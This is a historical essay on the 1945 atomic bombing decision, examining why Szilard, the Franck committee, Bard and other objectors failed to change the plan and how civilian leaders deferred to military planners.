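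They met Byrnes on 28 May, and he disagreed with them. He thought that possessing the bomb would make the Russians more manageable in eastern Europe, and The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* adds that he saw using it as a way to satisfy Congress, which had unknowingly paid for it. He refused to pass the memorandum to Truman. Four days later, at the Interim Committee, Byrnes recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible.

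### Would an open channel have changed the decision?

The Byrnes meeting is strong evidence against the claim that the objectors failed mainly because their messages were blocked. If their main problem had been that nobody in power heard them, a long conversation with the president's representative before the Interim Committee made its recommendation should have helped, but there is no sign that it did.

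A defender of the claim could answer that Byrnes was one more gatekeeper and that Truman might have responded differently. Szilard was also a poor envoy. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in making policy had made a bad impression, and Einstein had said in 1930 that Szilard tended to "overestimate the role of rational thought in human life". More importantly, the memorandum's main argument was the danger of an arms race with Russia, and Byrnes saw Russia as a reason to use the bomb. The moral argument in the petition, which scores of people signed, was never tested in a comparable way.

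These points have some force, but what is known of Truman does not suggest that he was open to persuasion. He had chosen Byrnes to hear the scientists. He later told a press conference that the bomb was "nothing else but an artillery weapon" and that using it was not a decision anyone had to worry about. His adviser Clark Clifford recalled him saying that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Both statements date from after the war, when Truman had reason to sound certain, so they are only weak evidence of how he would have responded to the petition in July.

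The Danish physicist Niels Bohr is a better test, because he did meet a president. Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before the war ended, as a first step towards international control. In 1944 he proposed this to Churchill, who angrily rejected it, and then to Roosevelt, who listened sympathetically and expected Churchill to change his mind. That September the two leaders signed a secret memorandum that rejected the proposal and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

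## Why did the objections come so late, and why was a nearly finished bomb hard to hold back?

When Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, they also agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", who should be warned that the bombardment would continue until they surrendered. The wording comes from the copy that Churchill enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Stimson had to ask the British for it because his own government had lost track of the agreement. Bernstein (1975) explains in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* that someone had misfiled the American copy because of its code name, "Tube Alloys", and that American officials did not see the terms until late June 1945. He finds no evidence that any of them noticed how tentative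 the wording was.

Roosevelt seems to have been unsure himself. In September 1944, three days after the agreement, he asked Vannevar Bush whether the United States should actually drop the bomb on Japan or only threaten to, after a full-scale test at home. Bush replied that they did not need to settle the question for some time, and Roosevelt agreed. Apart from one unreliable recollection, there is no sign that he returned to it before he died the following April. By the time the scientists raised much the same question in June 1945, the officials thought they had already answered it.

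### The order of events

| Date | Decisions and preparations | Objections | Days before Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 1944 | Roosevelt and Churchill agree that they might use the bomb against Japan | | 321 |
| December 1944 | | Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos | More than 220 |
| 25 March 1945 | | Einstein writes to Roosevelt on Szilard's behalf | 134 |
| By 23 April | Groves reports that a special bomber group is organised, trained and equipped | | 105 |
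| Late April | The Target Committee begins work | | About 100 |
| 1 June | The Interim Committee advises use as soon as possible, without warning | | 66 |
| 11 June | | The Franck Report | 56 |
| 16 July | First test of a bomb, in New Mexico | | 21 |
| 17 July | | Final version of Szilard's petition | 20 |
| 25 July | The army issues the strike order | | 12 |
| 6 August | Hiroshima | | 0 |

In the summer of 1945, officials acted before the scientists' objections reached them. The Interim Committee gave its advice ten days before the date of the Franck Report. Szilard finished his petition eight days before the strike order, the army's instruction to begin atomic attacks, but the petition was still on its way to Groves when the order went out.

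The gap is much wider if we measure from the start of production. OSTI dates Roosevelt's approval of full-scale plants to 28 December 1942, 952 days before Hiroshima. Franck and his colleagues wrote their report when 94 per cent of that time had passed, and Szilard finished his petition when 98 per cent had. A post on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog puts the crucial step earlier, in mid-1942, when Roosevelt approved bringing in the Army Corps of Engineers to manage production. Several countries had wartime research programmes, but only the United States moved from research to production. Anyone who wanted to prevent a bomb by 1945 would have done best to object in mid-1942. But the future objectors wanted the bomb then, and Szilard was still urging Bush to hurry in January 1944.

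### The fear of a German bomb

Most of the scientists saw no reason to object before 1945 because they thought they were in a race with Germany. Makhijani (1995) interviewed several of them fifty years later for *"Always" the target?*. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said that until Germany surrendered, they had believed it was the first target. Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium and later served on the Franck committee, remembered the same, though he thought they had perhaps moved away from the idea as Germany's defeat became more predictable.

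Some officials had been considering Japan as a target since 1943. On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, a small group of officers and science administrators above Groves, discussed where to drop the first bomb. Its members generally favoured a concentration of Japanese warships in the harbour of Truk, in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo, but others replied that the bomb should land in deep water, where the enemy could not easily salvage it if it failed to explode. They also thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn anything from a dud. In April 1945 Groves told Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Bethe was astonished when Makhijani told him about the 1943 discussion.

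"Always" is probably too strong. Makhijani himself calls the discussion at the 1943 meeting a blue-sky exercise, and in April 1945, with Germany collapsing, Groves had reason to present Japan as the plan all along. The choice of aircraft is better evidence, because it involved real preparation. In the second half of 1943 the project picked the B-29, a bomber that the air force never intended for Europe. But the B-29 also had the advantage of being American, which the head of the army air forces later insisted on. The evidence supports the weaker claim that officials assumed fairly early that they would use the bomb on Japan, and that they made no comparable plans for Germany.

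Makhijani asks how many scientists would have left if they had known this in 1943. We can't know, but their fear of Germany was then at its height, and many would surely have stayed to help the Allies get a bomb first, whatever the generals meant to do with it.

That fear continued after the reason for it had gone. According to *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report*, an essay on mistaken arms races, Germany had decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942, partly because its physicists and its armaments minister expected the work to take three or four years. The Allies learned this late in 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos discovered that the German project had made almost no progress, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down.

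Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, did resign when he learned that the Germans had given up on a bomb. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) describes him as the only project scientist to leave on moral grounds. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944. According to The Independent, he had heard an American general say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He stayed for another nine months because, as he explained in remarks reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat*, he was unhappy about the work but could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. He left for England before Christmas.

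Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project or on his colleagues. Security officers had compiled a thick dossier accusing him of being a spy. The authorities also forbade him to tell the other scientists why he was leaving, so he could not use his resignation to persuade anyone else. The same rule makes it hard to be certain that he was the only scientist who left for this reason, since any others would have had to keep quiet too.

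Scientists who believed in the German threat until the end lost their original reason for the work when Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. The Franck Report followed 34 days later, which is quick for a government committee. This suggests that the scientists objected late mainly because their motive for objecting came late. If the army had told everyone at Chicago what Alsos had found, the scientists might have had about five more months to object.

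But fear of Germany cannot be the whole explanation, because most scientists kept working after that fear had gone. In a 1985 essay that Makhijani quotes, Rotblat attributed this partly to "simple curiosity", the wish to see whether the calculations would come true, and said that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work. Many also had a good new reason to continue, since the war with Japan was still going on. The historian Robert Messer notes that Truman still invoked Germany in his first public statements on Hiroshima, presenting the bomb as a victory in a "race against the Germans", and that a few critics asked even then what this had to do with Japan.

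### What the scientists could still withhold

The project needed its scientists less as the work neared completion, though at different times in different places. The Met Lab became less essential first, and by 1945 Groves was keeping its staff on largely as insurance.

The uranium bomb no longer depended much on new physics either. It was a "gun-type" weapon, which fired one piece of uranium into another inside a barrel, and Ord rates the design as easy compared with the rest of the programme. The hard part was obtaining enough uranium-235, which by 1945 was the job of the people operating the plants at Oak Ridge. Groves told Stimson in his April report that he had based his plan of operations on this bomb because it was the more certain of the two.

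The scientists at Los Alamos had much more leverage over the plutonium bomb. It worked by implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and in April Groves reported that "scientific difficulties" had ended his hope of having it by late spring. If the physicists working on implosion had walked out that month, they could probably have delayed the weapon that destroyed Nagasaki, though they probably could not have prevented the attack on Hiroshima. After the successful test on 16 July, even they had little work left to withhold that would affect the war against Japan. Officials expected three more bombs in September and possibly seven or more in December.

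So by 1945 the scientists who objected most had little work left to withhold, while those at Los Alamos, who had more, mostly did not object. Withholding work earlier would also have been hard, because most of the scientists would have seen a strike in 1943 or 1944 as helping Hitler.

The scientists did keep some bargaining power through their future work. Bernstein finds that Byrnes was urging scientists to work on still more powerful bombs within weeks of the Japanese surrender. An official who wanted those bombs would have had some reason to keep the scientists happy in July, but there is no evidence that any objector threatened to withhold later work or that officials worried about this.

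### Two billion dollars and no debate

When historians write of the project's momentum, they mean that a costly, scheduled undertaking tends to continue to its planned end unless someone stops it. Cost was one source of that momentum. When Roosevelt approved the plants in December 1942, he had a report from Bush itemising half a billion dollars of spending. The total eventually passed $2 billion, according to OSTI.

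Congress never openly debated this spending. Stimson's under secretary, Robert Patterson (1945), wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the War Department had taken the money from appropriations for the Corps of Engineers and from a general fund for "expediting production". When the department needed more, officials mentioned the project to a few members of the House in closed session and off the record. In February 1945 Patterson asked a House subcommittee for permission to transfer more money to it. He told the members that the project was highly secret, was most important to winning the war, and had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

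The arrangement protected the project from Congress during the war but made trouble likely afterwards. Patterson warned Stimson that members were growing restless about the size and cost of something they could learn nothing about. By his count the project employed 120,000 people, so stories of waste were bound to reach Congress. Senator Truman, who chaired a committee on war spending, had already asked to investigate the project in March 1944 and been refused. He wrote to Stimson that the responsibility for any waste "rests squarely on the War Department". Thirteen months later he became president and took over responsibility for the project.

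Officials expected to be investigated if the project failed. Jack Madigan of the War Department said that if it succeeded there would be no investigation, and that if it did not, Congress would investigate nothing else. On 3 March 1945 Byrnes warned Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". The Nuclear Museum recounts that Byrnes, as director of war mobilisation, had made sure the project got the materials and money it needed, so he was exposed to that criticism himself.

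Makhijani treats these warnings as evidence that the cost of the bomb pushed officials towards using it. That goes a little further than what Byrnes wrote. Byrnes suspected at the time that the project might be a waste of money, and he worried that the bomb might not work. A successful test in the desert would have settled that worry without harming anyone in Japan.

The money spent on the bomb put heavy pressure on officials to finish it, but once it worked, the political danger of holding it back probably came more from casualties than from the money. If the war had gone on and Americans had later learned that the president had kept the bomb in storage, he would have had to explain the deaths of soldiers in the meantime. Bernstein doubts that policymakers could have justified holding it back to the public or to themselves.

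A nearly finished bomb was also hard to hold back for the simpler reason that most of the money had already been spent. Ord gives the example of gaseous diffusion, the main method of enriching uranium, which took 27 per cent of the whole budget. Building the plant accounted for 89 per cent of that. An official who decided against the bomb in 1942 would have saved a fortune and freed thousands of workers for other war work, but by July 1945 the same decision would have saved very little and given up a weapon that might end the war. The case for stopping was therefore weaker than it had been three years before, even for someone who ignored past spending.

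### The schedule

Groves was under time pressure from the start. In October 1942 Stimson ordered him to produce the bomb as early as possible to end the war, and to save even a single day if he could. Ord attributes the near-simultaneous completion of two quite different bombs to strict timetabling and a willingness to pay for it, since the project had to deliver before the war ended.

By the spring of 1945 other plans depended on this timetable. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) told Truman on 25 April that the weapon would in all probability be complete within four months. The planned date of the first test slipped from 4 July to 13 July and then to 16 July. Truman put off his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam so that he would know the test result. On 30 July Stimson cabled Truman that he needed the public announcement by 1 August because the schedule was "progressing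 so rapidly" (Truman Library, 1945).

The timetable hurt the case for a demonstration because officials discussed the idea before the bomb had been tested. Members of the Interim Committee talked about it over lunch on 31 May and worried that the bomb might fail and stiffen Japanese resistance. On 18 June John McCloy, an assistant secretary of war, proposed to Truman and his military chiefs that they warn the emperor about the bomb, and he too was told there was no assurance it would work. These fears were reasonable until the test on 16 July removed most of the basis for them. Groves called the test "successful beyond the most optimistic expectations" in *The Commanding General, Manhattan District Project (Groves) to the Secretary of War*.

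The idea of a demonstration then needed a new hearing within nine days, before the strike order. The Franck Report was five weeks old, and the committee had already rejected its proposal. Of the scientists' main documents, only Szilard's petition arrived at the right moment, but it did not ask for a demonstration. The Scientific Panel could have reconsidered the question, but nobody asked it to. Bernstein thinks its members might have given different advice after the test, or if they had known that the invasion was not due until about November.

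The officials did not think they had weeks to spare, although 87 days separated Hiroshima from the planned landing on 1 November. Bernstein shows that few of them expected one or two bombs to bring a quick surrender. They planned to drop at least three in August and more in September, and feared that even a slight delay could make the landing necessary. On that view, a demonstration would have taken a few weeks from the bombing campaign that was supposed to save the invasion force.

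Under the strike order, the air force was to drop further bombs after the first attack "as soon as made ready by the project staff", according to The President and the Bomb's *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*. The date of the second attack therefore depended on the technicians' progress and the weather. Nobody had to decide to bomb Nagasaki after seeing what had happened to Hiroshima, and three days was very little time for anyone to decide against it.

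### How far momentum explains the bombing

Makhijani makes the boldest claim about momentum, writing that by late 1944 and 1945 the project had become "unstoppable". Two other scholars have tried to explain this momentum. Stanley Goldberg argued that Groves raced to get both kinds of bomb into combat before Japan could surrender, because he had two enormous investments to justify and his own reputation to protect. Charles Thorpe, a sociologist who studied wartime Los Alamos, argued that the scientists felt carried along because their managers had organised the work around deadlines, which kept their attention on the next technical task and away from what the bomb was for.

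These explanations apply to different people. Thorpe's helps to explain why so few scientists at Los Alamos objected, but it cannot explain Truman's decision, because he had no laboratory deadlines to meet. Goldberg's explains the pace, and perhaps the short interval between the two attacks. It does not show that the bomb would have gone unused if Groves had been in less of a hurry, because Stimson, Byrnes and Marshall all wanted to end the war with it, independently of Groves.

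Bernstein argues that the bomb was hard to hold back mainly because Roosevelt's government had treated it as a legitimate weapon from the start, and Truman inherited both that assumption and the advisers who held it. As a new president following a revered one, Truman had no wish to challenge the policy. In Bernstein's view the bombing was "the implementation of an assumption", and officials thought carefully about how to use the bomb but not about whether to. Bureaucratic momentum and the small number of people involved reinforced the assumption. Bernstein notes that the final approval of the strike order cited Stimson, not Truman. Truman later recalled a meeting on 16 July at which he had consulted his advisers about using the bomb, but most of the men supposed to have attended did not remember it.

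Others hold that the leaders deliberately chose the bomb to end the war. Stimson, the most important person to hold this view, wrote after the war that victory was the dominant objective and that they should use the bomb if it could speed victory. His account could be self-serving, but documents from before the bombing support it. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) opened with the hope that the bomb would win the war sooner and save American lives.

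Bernstein agrees with those who see the bomb's use as a deliberate choice that the main aim was to end the war quickly. They differ on whether anyone seriously compared the bomb with other ways of doing so. Officials did discuss a demonstration and a warning, but one of those discussions took place over lunch, perhaps at a single table, and neither led anyone to study the alternative. Bernstein's account fits this evidence better, because it suggests that officials gave little thought to whether they could achieve their aim without the bomb.

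The word "unstoppable" is too strong for Bernstein's account, because he thinks officials might well have reconsidered if they had come to believe that using the bomb would damage relations with the Soviet Union, or if Marshall had pressed for delay. The Franck group had argued something close to the first point, but the officials shared Byrnes's belief that the bomb would make the Russians easier to deal with.

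An earlier start might not have helped. Bohr left the White House in August 1944, almost a year before Hiroshima, thinking he had won Roosevelt over. Bernstein suspects the president of "genial deception", since Roosevelt never acted on anything he had told Bohr.

### The halt of 10 August

Four days after Hiroshima, Truman stopped the atomic bombing. Groves had just told Marshall in a memorandum that the next bomb would be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August, about a week ahead of schedule. Under the original strike order, the bombing would have continued unless someone intervened. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that no more bombs were to be dropped without Truman's approval. Truman told the cabinet that the thought of "wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible" and that he did not like killing "all those kids", according to the diary of Henry Wallace,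 his secretary of commerce.

The halt is hard to reconcile with the idea that the project was unstoppable. The plants were still running and the money had already been spent, yet a single sentence held back the next bomb, and no one in the army is known to have resisted. Truman had the same authority in July. If the scientists had convinced him before the bomber took off for Hiroshima, he could have cancelled or delayed the mission, so in this sense even the petition of 17 July was not too late.

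But stopping had become much easier for Truman by 10 August. Japan had just offered to surrender if it could keep its emperor, and the Soviet Union had entered the war. Both kinds of bomb had worked in combat, so nobody could accuse the government of wasting $2 billion. The Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* records that even Groves recommended delaying the shipment to give the Japanese government time. This fits Goldberg's picture of him quite well, since he no longer had an investment to justify. Before Hiroshima, Truman would have had to stop the bomb without these advantages, on the basis of argument alone.

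Truman still accepted the bombing of cities after the halt. Conventional air raids on Japan continued, and he had kept the power to order another atomic attack. He was considering a third one on 14 August, hours before he received Japan's surrender, according to a British embassy telegram described in the National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017).

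## How far did civilian leaders and scientists defer to military planning?

Truman and most of the civilians around him left nearly every practical question about the bomb to the army until he halted the bombing on 10 August. In late March 1945 Stimson's under secretary, Robert Patterson, asked General Groves, who ran the project, whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. According to Groves's record, which Byers quotes, he replied that he had heard no such rumour and that holding back would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had permitted the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. Patterson outranked Groves, yet he took the general's answer on a question of national policy.

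Some of this deference was ordinary. *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, points out that presidents did not normally pick targets. But a weapon that could destroy most of a city raised political questions that ordinary bombs did not, and the civilians had to decide which of those questions to settle themselves.

### Targets, timing and the strike order

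The Interim Committee kept very few targeting decisions for itself. Its resolution of 1 June, which advised early use, recognised that the final selection of the target was "essentially a military decision". When the members confirmed their advice on 21 June, they described a war plant and the houses around it as a "dual target" (wording reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books, 2008), and left the planners to find sites that fit.

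Many of those planners were scientists, including eight of the twelve regular participants in the Target Committee's meeting on 10 May. At its first meeting, on 27 April, the committee had listed 17 possible targets, and the Nuclear Secrecy Blog notes that its members worried about finding enough left to bomb, since the air force was burning down city after city. According to the minutes in Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945), on 10 May the committee gave its top rating to Kyoto and Hiroshima. Kyoto had a million people, and because it was an intellectual centre, the committee thought its residents "more apt to appreciate the significance" of the weapon. Hiroshima had an army depot and a port, and the nearby hills might focus the blast. The committee also wanted the first use to be spectacular enough for the whole world to recognise the bomb's importance.

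The committee agreed that any small, strictly military objective should lie inside a much larger area that the blast could damage, so that a badly aimed bomb would not be wasted. This rule, adopted for a technical reason, all but excluded a purely military target. Malloy, in *The Rules of Civilized Warfare*, finds that early discussions in Washington concerned a military target and that the assumption that cities would be the main target apparently began at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944. If he is right, the civilians who deferred to military planning were partly deferring to physicists and engineers. William Parsons, a naval officer and one of the Los Alamos planners, argued for aiming at a city centre because there "the human and material destruction would be obvious" (quoted in Government Executive).

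The Target Committee did leave one question to higher authority, whether to bomb the emperor's palace. It declined to recommend the bombing and said that any such proposal should come from "authorities on military policy". Its members evidently distinguished technical advice from policy, but they treated the choice of a city of a million people as a technical matter.

The planners were also willing to wait for good weather. They wanted the crew to see the target, so from the beginning their schedule allowed for a delay of one day to three weeks until the forecast was clear. Nobody had scheduled time for a warning, and officials in Washington thought they could not spare the time for a demonstration, although it might have taken about as long as the weather delay.

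An army memorandum of 24 July (National Security Archive, 1945) set out the chain of command. Groves directed the bomb project overall, and General Carl Spaatz commanded the air operations. The next day's strike order named Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki as the final targets. It left the military to decide when to attack and which of these cities to hit.

Truman issued no separate written order, but he knew of the plan. On 24 July Stimson showed him a telegram with the expected dates. By Stimson's account, Truman was "highly delighted" and said the telegram gave him his cue for the Potsdam Declaration, which means he was timing his diplomacy to fit the army's schedule.

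### How Stimson kept Kyoto off the list

Stimson's refusal to let Kyoto be bombed is the main evidence that a civilian could overrule the planners. The Target Committee kept its minutes in the offices of Groves, Oppenheimer and Parsons, and Stimson learned the names of the cities from Groves at a meeting on 30 May. Groves later recalled that Stimson called himself "the kingpin" on this matter and said nobody would overrule him. "I don't want Kyoto bombed," Stimson said. Two days later he told General Henry Arnold, the head of the army air forces, that Kyoto was the one city they must not bomb without his permission.

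The Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes Groves's repeated attempts to change Stimson's mind about Kyoto, and the project's files contain a data sheet on the city's war factories dated 2 July, a month after Stimson's refusal. Stimson took the matter to Truman again at Potsdam on 24 July. He warned that so "wanton" an act might leave the Japanese bitter enough to side with the Russians after the war, and Truman agreed emphatically. The target list issued the next day omitted Kyoto and included Nagasaki for the first time. In his interview of about 1963, Groves praised Stimson for saving the city, but Wellerstein observes that Groves still regarded the episode as "interference".

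Stimson prevailed mostly because of his office. As secretary of war he was the superior of both Groves and Arnold, so he could instruct them without having to persuade them. He also saw the target list eight weeks before it became final. Once Truman supported him, no one could appeal to a higher authority.

Stimson succeeded partly because he was asking for little. The army gave up Kyoto but kept its weapon, its schedule and several other targets. Historians disagree about his motives, and there is little evidence to settle the matter. Some stress his conscience, others post-war relations with Japan, and popular accounts mention a visit to the city in the 1920s. But the argument he recorded making to Truman was strategic, and it appealed to a worry about Russia that Truman already had.

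Stimson was much less forceful about the bombing of cities in general. At the same meeting on 1 June, he asked Arnold why Tokyo had burned when he had been promised precision bombing. Arnold answered that Japanese industry was scattered among workers' houses, so the air force could not destroy it without harming more civilians than in Europe. He said the air force was trying to limit the damage. Stimson wrote down the explanation and moved on to Kyoto. He had as much formal authority over the fire raids as over the atomic target list, but stopping them would have meant rejecting the air force's account of how to defeat Japan.

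### What Truman understood

Stimson's argument for sparing Kyoto may have left Truman with a false picture of Hiroshima. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to use the bomb so that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". He wrote that the target would be "a purely military one", although every city on the list was full of civilians.

Most scholars have not taken that entry as a statement of what Truman believed, but Wellerstein does. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, a summary of his 2025 book, he argues that Truman probably thought Hiroshima was a military base. On this account, Truman heard Stimson contrast Hiroshima with Kyoto and took this for a choice between a base and a city. He learned the truth on 8 August, when the mission to Nagasaki was already under way, and he had no warning of that second attack. Wellerstein blames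 Truman's lack of curiosity about nuclear matters and does not accuse Stimson of misleading him.

The telegram of 24 July makes the point about the second attack quite plausible. It gave dates only for the type of bomb tested in New Mexico, with the first ready about 6 August and the next about 24 August. It omitted the untested uranium bomb, which was due at nearly the same time as the first of these. A reader who did not distinguish the two types would have expected one bomb and then a pause of more than two weeks.

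The claim about Hiroshima is harder to accept in full. In his diary for 6 June, quoted by the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Stimson recorded telling Truman he feared the air force would destroy so much of Japan that the bomb would lack "a fair background" against which to prove its power. Truman laughed and said he understood. That background could hardly have been anything but a built-up area. According to Byers, historians believe Truman met Byrnes on 1 June, after the Interim Committee had agreed on its advice. If Byrnes repeated that advice fully, Truman also heard about the workers' houses.

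On 9 August, Truman wrote to Senator Richard Russell of his "humane feeling for the women and children in Japan". Wellerstein once also cited this as a sign that Truman still believed the targets were military. But if Truman had learned otherwise on 8 August, as Wellerstein now holds, the letter is better evidence of how Truman reacted to the news. The weaker claim that Truman never asked how many civilians would die seems safe.

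Truman later claimed more responsibility for the decision than the record supports, according to the National Security Archive. In a speech he drafted for a journalists' dinner in December 1945, he called the bombing "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" and said he had made it at Potsdam. The Archive finds that he had simply concurred with Stimson, Groves and others, and had a say only on Kyoto. Groves described the president's role as "one of noninterference".

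If Wellerstein is even partly right, Truman might have been more open to an argument about civilians than his public remark about an artillery weapon suggests. When military leaders pressed for control of the bombs in July 1948, he refused, telling them in a secret meeting that "this isn't a military weapon" because it wiped out women and children. If he had held that view in July 1945, he would have had good reason to question the target list. There is no sign that anyone made that argument to him then about any city except Kyoto.

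### The Scientific Panel's disclaimer

The scientists closest to the officials also deferred, though they gave a great deal of advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the Panel's statement of 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could propose no technical demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They ended the statement in the next paragraph by saying that they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems raised by atomic power.

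Both judgements lay outside the competence the four men claimed. A physicist could estimate how bright the flash would be over an uninhabited island and how likely the bomb was to fail. But predicting whether the Japanese cabinet would surrender after seeing it required knowledge of Japanese politics, and deciding whether an alternative was "acceptable" meant weighing American lives, Japanese lives and the risk of an arms race. If they had kept strictly to their disclaimer, they would have described what a demonstration could show and left the rest to Stimson.

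In fairness to the Panel, the committee had asked for its opinion on first use, and refusing to answer would not have helped much. Its members also said, correctly, that they were among the few citizens who had been able to think about these problems for years. They may have added the disclaimer out of honest modesty, as a warning not to give their view too much weight.

The disclaimer still hurt the objectors more than the Panel. The committee already favoured immediate use, so the Panel's endorsement did not need to rest on special competence. Franck and Szilard were asking officials to change course on political grounds, and four eminent colleagues had now written that scientists had no special standing on political questions. Oppenheimer, who signed for the Panel, used much the same argument to talk Teller out of the petition. A month before signing the Panel's statement, he had presented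 the agenda at the meeting in his office where participants ranked Japanese cities for destruction.

### The Chicago poll

The Panel had told the officials that scientific opinion ranged widely, and the Met Lab poll that Nichols relied on showed the same. At Compton's suggestion, the chemist Farrington Daniels, who directed the laboratory's work at Chicago, had eight section chiefs show five options to some of their staff. Each voter put the number of their choice in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 ballots, from about two-thirds of the academic staff outside the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, which Daniels did not poll.

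| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
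| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Eighty-seven per cent would accept military use if Japan went on fighting (the sum of the first three rows), and 83 per cent wanted some kind of demonstration before military use or instead of it (the sum of the middle three).

The second option, which Nichols counted as support for the army's plans, was ambiguous. It could mean bombing an isolated naval base or a city with a garrison, and in the latter case the bombing of Hiroshima could itself count as the demonstration. None of the five options mentioned cities or civilians. The question referred to "any new weapons that may develop" without naming the atomic bomb, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*.

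Compton made the result even vaguer. When Washington asked on 23 July what he thought, he replied that his vote was "with the majority", and that the bomb should be used "but no more drastically than needed to bring surrender" (quoted by JF Ptak Science Books). But no option had a majority. The most popular one required a pause for Japan to surrender, and Compton replaced that requirement with a general wish for restraint.

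The poll took place about a week before the strike order, too late to have much effect. Daniels dated the voting to Thursday 18 July, although the 18th was a Wednesday. The poll is more useful as a sign of the advice officials would have received if they had consulted the laboratory properly. Only 13 per cent chose an option that ruled out military use, so a fair summary would have given Stimson support for trying something else first but very little for forgoing military use altogether.

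### Ralph Bard's dissent

Bard, the under secretary of the navy, went further than anyone else on the Interim Committee in opposing use of the bomb without warning. He had been with the committee earlier in June when it agreed to recommend such use. On 27 June, in *Memorandum by Ralph A. Bard, Undersecretary of the Navy* (1945), he told Stimson that ever since he had been in touch with the programme he had felt that Japan should have "some preliminary warning", perhaps two or three days before the attack. His reasons were America's position as a humanitarian nation and its people's sense of fair play.

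He suspected that the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender, and he also proposed that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives on the coast of China after the Potsdam conference. The emissaries could explain Russia's position, give some information about the bomb, and offer whatever assurances Truman cared to make about the emperor and the treatment of Japan after unconditional surrender.

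Bard thought that nobody in the country could usefully estimate the chances of this working, and that "the only way to find out is to try it out". The Scientific Panel had started from a similar admission of ignorance eleven days earlier but had concluded in favour of military use. Bard's reasoning is better if trying risked as little as he supposed. He saw nothing in particular to lose, but Groves would have pointed to the loss of surprise, and the bomb was still untested.

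Bard's memorandum had no visible effect on the policy, although it went to Secretary of War Stimson without passing through Groves. Bard was a navy official on an advisory committee for an army project, and he had no authority over Groves or Arnold. He was also asking for more than Stimson had needed to do to spare Kyoto, which was only to forbid an attack on one city. Stimson would have had to reopen advice that the committee had confirmed six days before, and persuade Truman and Byrnes to negotiate with Japan before the army used the bomb.

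## Which of these causes mattered most?

Ralph Bard had a seat on the Interim Committee, Byrnes gave Szilard a long hearing, and the scientists at Los Alamos knew more about the bomb than almost anyone at the other sites. None of this changed the plan to use it. Rank, access and information may still have mattered, because each case removed only one obstacle and the others were enough to prevent a change.

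Los Alamos is the weakest test, because most of its scientists knew how the bomb worked but not how the government meant to use it.

The Byrnes meeting is better evidence, because Szilard argued his case in person four days before the committee gave its advice. Someone more tactful would still have had to change Byrnes's mind about Russia.

Bard's failure shows that rank and information were not enough. But he objected alone, after the committee had given its advice and confirmed it, so his case can't show whether the officials would have listened to an earlier objection.

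A better test would be a case in which several obstacles were absent at once, and two disputes over the next five years came close to that. The scientists won much of what they wanted in the first, in 1946, and lost the second, in 1950.

### The May–Johnson bill

The Interim Committee had also drafted a law on the peacetime control of atomic energy. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the draft reached Truman soon after the fighting ended, and on 3 October 1945 he urged Congress to pass the resulting May–Johnson bill quickly. The bill would have set up a commission with sweeping powers, which Groves, Bush and Conant told the House were necessary to prevent misuse of atomic energy. Lawrence, Fermi and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge did not, which was much the same split as in July.

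This time the objectors could argue in public. The American Physical Society describes an unprecedented publicity campaign that autumn and winter, and extensive lobbying in Washington. The scientists argued for civilian control of atomic energy and international control of atomic weapons, and said that secrecy rules would damage research. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that their protests flooded the House Military Affairs Committee, which began to overhaul the bill. Some scientists talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. Others testified before Congress or spoke to the press, and TIME noted that Harold Urey, who had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes, favoured a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons.

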